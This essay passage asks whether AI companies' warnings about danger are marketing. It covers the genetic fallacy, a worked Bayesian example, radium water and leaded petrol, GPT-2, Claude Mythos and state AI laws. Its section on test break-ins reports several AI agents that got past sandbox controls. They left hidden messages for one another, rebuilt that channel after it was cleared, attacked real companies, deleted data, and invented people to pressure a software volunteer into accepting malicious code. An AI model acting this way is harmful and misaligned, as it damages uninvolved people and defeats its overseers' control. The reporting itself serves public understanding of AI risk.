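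Critics also make the opposite complaint, that the warnings include no predictions that could turn out wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when AI will become dangerous, which protects him from a failed prediction but also makes his view harder to test. A critic cannot consistently say that the same argument has failed and that it is impossible to test. The complaint about testing is the stronger of the two, and people who give these warnings could answer it by saying what they expect to see within two or three years if they are right, and what would change their minds.

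The broader version of the charge is that every new technology frightens people. At the same conference, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity to be the end of the world. The actual fears were of harms much smaller than extinction. Victorian doctors speculated, wrongly, that the jolting and speed of trains drove passengers mad, and some railways required insane people to travel in a separate carriage. New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead wires in 1889, after a lineman, John Feeks, died on them in public, and they demanded that companies bury the cables.

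In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he believed that it might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the possibility and agreed that there was no danger. There is no such agreement about AI, because many of the field's leading researchers are worried. They may be wrong, but their concern makes past mistaken public panics a poor guide to this case.

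The year 2000 bug shows how hard it can be to judge a warning afterwards. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years and billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people decided there had never been a problem. If warnings lead AI companies to make their systems safer, people will probably say the same about AI risk.

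### Warnings that feed the hype

History offers some support for the remaining premise, that inflated beliefs make talk about risk more speculative. Newspapers mentioned loss of control more often as excitement about AI grew after 2009. But the main arguments about risk are older than the boom, so hype seems to have done more to publicize them than to create them.

Marcus thinks that warnings about AI can also feed the hype. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who warned of imminent AGI helped persuade politicians that language models would decide the future. When Dario Amodei refused to let the American military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones without human control, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned on the company. Marcus suggests that such hype may have been part of the reason. This is a guess, and the military has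 wanted better weapons with or without hype, but warnings could plausibly increase the danger they describe in this way.

Marcus and Newport have both kept their expectations of AI low but are still interested in its risks. In his September 2026 essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that companies could do damage by pursuing superintelligence. So the deflation argument describes some people, but these two are writers who study AI for a living, and they had worked out what they thought was dangerous before the disappointment came.

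### A crash as an opening

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner who wants to restrict AI companies, agreed with Todd that a crash would make people ridicule talk of powerful AI, but he welcomed one anyway. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Ellen, 2025), he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. If investors stopped covering the losses, he argued, executives would be too short of money and too distracted to resist new restrictions, journalists would become hostile, and the public would be furious about the waste. He thought AI safety specialists were poorly placed to use this opportunity because they had spent years advising the companies from inside. He looked instead to artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, religious groups and families harmed by deepfakes.

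Ellen's plan avoids the weakness Leicht identified, because those groups' complaints don't depend on AI being powerful. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator has the same complaint whether or not the company that made it is profitable.

Readers of his post objected that a crash would hurt the owners of data centres most, and that they would have to rent out their chips cheaply. AI companies could then cut their research spending, keep selling their existing products and wait for investors to return. Ellen granted much of this, but also worried that cheap computing would let researchers who had been busy with commercial products look for better methods. Another reader doubted there would be much outrage, because the people who lost money would be investors who knew they were gambling.

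Ellen expected the bubble to burst by 2027, and it had not done so by early December 2026. Even without a crash, politicians became more willing to restrict AI companies. Congress became alarmed in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon warned that AI was becoming too powerful.

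## Can a technology be dangerous however it is marketed?

How dangerous an AI system is depends on its abilities, how it behaves when it uses them, and what people have connected it to. A crash in AI shares or alarm in Congress doesn't change what the system can do. An agent that can move money is less dangerous if it sticks to its instructions than if it improvises, and in either case it is safer with access to a test account than to a company's real one. Renaming the agent a "text prediction tool" wouldn't change which account it can access. A buyer can't work out any of this from the product's name or from the seller's reasons for choosing it.

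For this reason, Eric Siegel could not infer that AI will never kill anyone from the premise that it is only a brand. Nor can anyone infer that a machine is dangerous from its frightening name. Overselling can lead people to trust a product too much, but finding out how much harm that does still requires examining the product and its users.

### Radium water and Ethyl petrol

In the 1920s William Bailey, who falsely claimed to be a medical doctor, sold bottled water containing dissolved radium under the name Radithor. He promoted it as a treatment for fatigue, impotence and many other complaints. The cures were imaginary, but the label accurately described the product as "Certified Radioactive Water". Eben Byers, a rich industrialist, began drinking Radithor for an injured arm in 1927 and drank about 1,400 bottles. The radium settled in his bones, and he lost most of his jaw before he died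 in 1932.

Radithor contained enough radium to be dangerous, but many other radium tonics contained too little to hurt anyone. Sellers advertised both kinds in much the same way, and people could tell them apart only by measuring their radioactivity. A sceptic who saw through Bailey's promises might therefore have mistaken Radithor for expensive but harmless water. To protect the public from fraud, the American Medical Association for years approved devices for making radioactive drinking water only if they made the water radioactive enough. As a result, it rejected the devices least likely to do harm.

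Leaded petrol was dangerous even though its sellers made no extravagant promises. Engineers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and the company sold it as "Ethyl", a name that left out the lead. Its advertisements truthfully promised a smoother and more powerful engine. In October 1924 five men died after working with the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research and had recently taken time off to recover from lead poisoning, responded by washing his hands in the compound and breathing its vapour in front of reporters.

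Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease at Harvard, was among those who warned that exhaust from leaded petrol, sold as Ethyl, would slowly poison the public. Sales continued for decades, and researchers later showed that lead lowers children's intelligence. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Ethyl did what its advertisements promised, so a regulator who checked only those promises would have found nothing wrong.

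These two cases show that we can't infer that a product is safe from its advertising, whether that advertising is false or honest. Two cases are too few to establish how often oversold products are dangerous, and many such products are merely useless.

### The genetic fallacy

The argument that AI can't be very dangerous because AI companies profit from fear commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. Rejecting his idea because it came from a daydream would have been a mistake, since benzene does have a ring.

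Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that whether talk of AI danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They make the argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. To judge the danger, they say, people have to ask how very capable machines would behave, for example whether anyone could build one that stayed friendly after it surpassed human intelligence. They accept that chief executives deserve some cynicism and that the executives' motives are a little evidence of how far to trust them.

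Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they gave their warnings before the companies had anything to sell. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI would be foolish, and advised Dario Amodei against his push to make models ever larger. They then list people with no financial stake in the companies who have expressed concern, including academics, members of Congress and the late Pope. This part of their reply is about who is speaking, which they had just told readers to set aside. It fairly answers the charge that the warnings began as publicity, but it can't show that the warnings are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to sell, which by their own rule doesn't count against their argument.

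Their advice to examine the arguments directly is sound but hard to follow. Most people can't test a language model for dangerous behaviour, any more than Byers could test his water. They have to rely partly on what others tell them, so it is reasonable to ask why those people are telling them. It is a fallacy to treat the source of a claim as settling whether it is true, but not to consider the source when deciding how much weight to give someone's word.

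### How much to discount a warning

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much a company's motive should matter when it warns about its own AI system. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and its maker issues a public warning for 90% of its dangerous systems. How much a warning should change the 20% estimate then depends on how often the company would also warn about a harmless system.

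Suppose that of 100 such systems, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. The company warns about 18 of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, which is 8. Of the 26 warnings, 18 are about dangerous systems, so a system has a 69% chance of being dangerous if the company warns about it, compared with 20% before any warning. The table repeats the calculation for companies that are more eager to advertise and so warn about more of their harmless systems. All the rates are invented.

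| Share of harmless systems the company warns about | Warnings about dangerous systems | Warnings about harmless systems | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger if it says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 18 | 24 | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% | 20% |

A motive to advertise can therefore make a warning worthless. The company in the bottom row warns about nearly everything, so someone who hears its warning learns nothing from it and should keep their original estimate of 20%, not lower it to zero. Sceptics who say that a company would have issued the warning anyway have a good reason to ignore it, but not a reason to think the system is safe.

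A warning should reduce concern only if companies warn more often about harmless systems than about dangerous ones. This could happen if companies with weak products exaggerated their dangers to make them seem powerful, while companies with dangerous products kept quiet on their lawyers' advice. Suppose 20% of systems were dangerous, and companies warned about 30% of those and 60% of the harmless ones. Then 11% of the systems that came with warnings would be dangerous.

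Anyone who finds AI companies' warnings reassuring needs evidence that companies exaggerate the danger of harmless systems and play down the danger of dangerous ones. The second half of this pattern is realistic, since the makers of Ethyl played down the danger of their product. But the companies' desire for investors' money isn't enough to establish the whole pattern, because it would give them a reason to exaggerate the danger of harmless and dangerous systems alike.

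Nobody knows the real rates, and people can't take their starting estimate from the warnings they are trying to judge. What AI systems have already done is a good source for that estimate.

### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. These were events rather than forecasts, and people outside the companies could confirm some of them.

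The attack on Hugging Face was the most elaborate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test asked agents to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had cut off the agents' access to the internet and meant them to work separately, but they got online, left messages for one another on a shared server, divided up the work and looked for answers on other companies' machines. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the marking required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

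OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were misaligned with the tasks it had set. It blamed several tendencies, including cheating to get a high score and persisting with tasks that seemed impossible. It called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed.

The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw that got them online, whereas human mistakes in setting up the tests had connected Anthropic's and Meta's models to the internet.

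Google's tests took place in May. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that the Gemini model guessed a password in one case and used publicly available login details in two others. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that the model treated the three sites as part of the test and stopped each time. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the access to an error by Google's testing partner.

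The partner was Irregular, a firm that also tested Meta's Muse Spark model. Muse Spark used a security flaw to enter another company's systems and reportedly changed something there. Irregular said this involved neither an escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta blamed the set-up and promised a full account after its investigation.

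Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, which the company considered closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by its models. The test instructions had said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, and the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and revised its view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

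The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious program to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points partway through the episode with different evidence. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless.

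The company's other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually carried on when the researchers replayed the episode. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had tried to hide its actions or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

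Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no models, saw something similar in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by several models at a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

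AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off some safety filters and not told them what was forbidden online. It couldn't be sure how far the models thought the scenario was fictional. A follow-up in October made an innocent explanation harder to believe. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 persisted even when testers told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Companies sell all these models as AI, so the name would not have helped anyone predict which ones would attack.

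Some people suspected that the disclosures were advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He may be right about the announcement, but the break-in still happened. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face had published its own account five days before OpenAI did.

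Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events in an attack run by AI agents. When the company reported the attack to the police, it did not know whose model was responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column complaining that few people would face what the attack implied, begins by disclosing that the author's fiancé works at Anthropic. That is a reason to read the column more carefully, but it does not change what happened to Hugging Face's servers.

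These incidents are good evidence that some current agents will attack uninvolved people when given a hacking task without the usual safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them not from hacking tests, and found no other case as serious as the four. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely unless someone tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. None of the models was superintelligent or killed anyone.

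### Harm without superintelligence

Cal Newport, who gives the best sceptical answer, accepts that the break-ins happened but disputes what they imply. He wrote his September essay the day after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people. He accepts that they are sincere but thinks they are wrong, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligent machine. He argues that nobody knows how to make one or even whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that models will work out the missing steps by improving themselves, which he regards as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

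Newport nevertheless thinks the companies are dangerous, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He regards the Hugging Face attack as an example. Millions of programmers use agents with few problems, he says, but OpenAI removed the restrictions on many agents and contained them poorly, because it badly wanted a high score on a hacking test. He compares this to sending experimental driverless cars onto a motorway, hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on like this, but not extinction.

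Much of this argument is about motives. Newport is predicting how people will behave, and their beliefs and ambitions are good evidence about that, so the argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. A company that thinks it is in a race may well test its models carelessly. But that belief can't show how capable its next model will be. For predictions about capability, Newport relies on a separate claim about the limits of language models.

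That claim now looks less secure than his account of the companies' carelessness. In November, METR credited AI with most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It also ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

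People are poor judges of their own productivity, and these figures came partly from informal polls. Human researchers also remained in charge and mostly used the models as assistants. So METR did not find a machine that improves itself without human help, and its report does not settle whether self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. But self-improvement is no longer only speculation by futurists, because models are now helping to build their successors.

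Newport also thinks the harm is avoidable, because companies could concentrate on useful products and follow ordinary safety rules in their research. One of his readers objected that somebody will run capable agents unsupervised for long periods whatever OpenAI does, so companies have to test them that way first. This is a reason to run such tests, but it doesn't justify weak containment. OpenAI has since begun building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access further, much as Newport would want.

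Another reader argued that agents don't have to be superintelligent to cause extreme harm, because large numbers of them could attack banks or communications faster than people could repair the damage. If so, Newport's distinction between mayhem and catastrophe depends on how well banks and communications would withstand such attacks, and a limit on the intelligence of language models wouldn't be enough to rule out catastrophe.

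Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give more detailed reasons to doubt that AI could cause human extinction. They were responding to the May 2023 statement on extinction, and they make their argument without mentioning anyone's marketing. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent machine would have good reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran themselves. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could intervene at every major step. They accept that AI could kill millions of people by accident, for instance if a government connected it to nuclear weapons, but they think a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to do that than a superintelligent one.

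One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which might prefer the public not to worry about extinction. Dismissing the article for that reason would repeat the mistake of people who dismiss Anthropic's warnings because the company is selling shares.

The argument that AI depends on us is persuasive for the near future, since no current model could keep a power station running for long without people. It is less persuasive in the long term, because many companies are trying to automate the work that makes AI dependent on us. It also relies on people recognising a dangerous step. At OpenAI, one team noticed an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with the resulting security problem in early July did not understand the board's significance. The company cleared the board, the tests resumed, and the agents rebuilt it within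 days. A fully automated chip industry would be much harder to overlook than messages on a server, but people would still have to agree that it was dangerous and be willing to stop it.

The disagreement between the sceptics and the companies is therefore mainly about what AI will be able to do. They start from different figures in the earlier calculation. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 1% instead of 20%, and hears a warning from the most reliable company in the table, should raise it only to about 8%. That person could trust Anthropic completely and still be much less worried than its employees. To change that person's mind, the employees would have to offer evidence about the machines, since proof of their sincerity would make little difference.

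Newport and Amodei both treat the Hugging Face attack as a serious warning. Newport expects more break-ins of roughly the same kind, while Amodei fears that agents could take over the internet. Tests of how well agents can spread, cooperate and resist removal would help show which view is closer to the truth.

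## How can a warning be checked when the company giving it stands to profit?

AI companies run most of the tests for dangerous abilities on their own models and decide which results to publish. When a company withholds a model because it says the model is dangerous, outsiders lose the easiest way to check that claim. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for this reason in 2019, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

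### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but released only a version about a twelfth of the full model's size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Newspapers reduced this to a story about an AI that was too dangerous to release.

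OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, hardly better than the 6.72 for a version half its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two recent Brown University graduates had released their own copy in August, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

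The lack of misuse could mean that the warning was mistaken or that the delay worked. The Brown copy makes the first explanation more likely, because anyone could download it and no wave of abuse followed. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm, since in 2024 it began reporting propaganda campaigns that used its later models, but it had expected that harm sooner and from a weaker model.

Sceptics have cited the episode ever since. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay about Anthropic's warnings of autumn 2026, treats the GPT-2 warning as the first in seven years of similar warnings from the industry, and notes that Dario Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. That record is a fair reason to demand measurements the next time Amodei calls a model dangerous, but it can't replace them. GPT-2 could barely keep a story coherent for a page, so its harmlessness is weak evidence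 about a model that can break into a network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems, but did not put the model on general sale. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

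Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the announcement was hype because the public could not evaluate the model. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman called restricting the model "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and offers to sell the people below a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands.

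Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his remark needs as much checking as the warning he was mocking. OpenAI soon restricted one of its own security tools, which makes it harder to treat limited access as a sign of salesmanship. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in free use of its models. Free use is a common way to win large customers, so Glasswing may have been both a precaution and a promotion.

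Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Fable 5's safeguards pass questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, to a limited group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. By then about 50 organisations had joined Glasswing and the company was adding more, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

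A cynic could call the two months a teaser campaign, while Anthropic's defenders could say it needed the time to build the safeguards. The dates fit both accounts. The public release did not test the original warning, because the version most people can use refuses the tasks the warning was about.

### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute received early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute's job was to find out what the model could do, not to judge the company's motives. The institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

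The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

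These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in June and treated Anthropic's announcement as two claims. The first was that Mythos is much better at exploiting flaws that somebody has already found. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend (with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found that critics who had argued that GPT-5.5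 was just as good and had caused no disaster were relying on scores from an earlier version of Mythos or on tests too easy to separate the two models.

The second claim, about finding flaws, was harder to judge. Among 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had just received a great deal of free computing to search with, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing. The maintainers of curl, heavily inspected software that other AI tools had already searched, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the advantage of Mythos was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

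Epoch made its own judgement, but partly from evidence that was not independent. Anthropic had designed one of the tests that contributed most to the result, and several reports came from companies in Glasswing. That makes the AI Security Institute's results more valuable, and they also show a clear advance. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics accused of alarmism over the announcement, still gave a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities. His estimate is easier to understand if the claim is split into two parts, because one is well supported and the other remains doubtful.

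### Questions to ask about a warning

The Mythos dispute became more productive when people started asking what the model could do instead of whether the warning was marketing. They could do this because Anthropic's claim was specific enough to test and people outside the company were able to test it. When a warning comes from someone with a product to sell, it also helps to ask whether the speaker gave anything up by issuing it and whether there is a date by which it could turn out to be false. The table applies all four criteria to the two withheld models and to the view of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

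| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Extinction above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific? | It listed kinds of abuse, but not how much to expect | A leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | It has a number and a period, but no stated route |
| Has an outsider measured it? | Several university teams studied the model | The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI supported half of it | Nobody can measure it directly |
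| Did it cost the speaker anything? | Little, because OpenAI was not selling the model | Some months of general sales, offset by publicity | Little money, though it may have embarrassed his employer |
| Could it turn out false by a date? | OpenAI set a review after six months | Yes, as soon as outsiders had access | Barely, even after ten years |

A company can easily overstate how much it sacrificed by acting on its own warning, and it has a reason to do so if it wants a reputation for sacrifice. Such claims are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

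The same problem arose on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches objected that no outsider had seen the original schedule or would see when training began. But its essay also mentions that Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. This is the best evidence that the delay was real, because a company that lies in a prospectus can face legal action.

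Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but there is no sign that they punished the company for it. Even a sacrifice that outsiders could verify would show only that the company believed its warning, so measurement by outsiders is a better test of whether the warning is right.

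### Why an extinction percentage is hard to check

Hubinger's estimate does badly in the table, although it has both a number and a deadline. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another at 1%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. The first forecaster gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%, so if humanity survives the decade, our confidence in the second should rise from 50% to only about 52%. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

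People can usually check a small probability by collecting many cases. An insurer can check its estimate of fire risk by counting fires across a hundred thousand houses, which it couldn't do with only one. But extinction has no similar past cases to count, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected.

Hubinger's 10% estimate may still be right, but it can't be checked, and neither can an estimate of 0.1%. So nobody should treat 10% as a finding, and it should carry much less weight than the institute's 73%.

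People who give such estimates can make them easier to check by stating the steps that lead to their conclusion. A person who expects extinction probably also expects AI to take over most AI research, agents to escape from well-built test environments, and monitoring software to miss a growing share of the agents' misconduct. They could give each step a date and a way to measure it. If the steps have not happened by those dates, they should lower their estimate, and if the steps happen on time, sceptics should raise theirs. Amodei came closer to this in September, when he worried that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. That period ends in September 2027, but because he said "could", he would still be able to say he was right about the possibility if no takeover had happened by then.

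### Laws that require evidence

Checks like these depend on a company's cooperation unless a law requires them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

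SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, this applies to a company that invents a danger as well as to one that hides it. A claim about a model's hacking skill could be checked against the company's records, but a sincere guess about human extinction would probably fall under the good-faith exception.

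New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for companies of that size. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. An audit adds an outside check to what a company discloses about itself, but the auditor may confirm that the company followed its own plan without showing that the plan was good enough.

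*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), describes California's approach as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the government power to verify their claims, which is supposed to produce evidence for later laws. The report itself shows how few independent experts there are, since one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

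The California and New York laws also use a training threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to identify frontier models. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some of the most capable. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that he said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish thinks may cover more of its own models than of its competitors'. Judged by what the company stood to lose, this statement is more convincing than most, because it gave competitors useful information and invites more regulation of Anthropic.

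Auditors also need permission to publish what they find. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report make the report harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other companies is a serious reason, but a company could give it whether the hidden evidence was alarming or weak. A government auditor bound to secrecy could at least see the evidence and say whether the published conclusion follows from it.

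### A common yardstick

A warning that the next model will be dangerously capable is easier to check if people have agreed beforehand how to measure capability. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure from pretraining in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model's loss on a piece of text is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that piece coming next. The developer averages this loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

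Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is like giving the correct next piece of code a 37% chance every time. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, or 47%, a model had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. The measure is attractive because it can be taken before anyone has thought of a test for the new ability.

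Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure, which he thought was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, but called the measure at least half blind. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit of 0.70, though precise, would therefore give only a vague idea of how dangerous a model at that limit would be.

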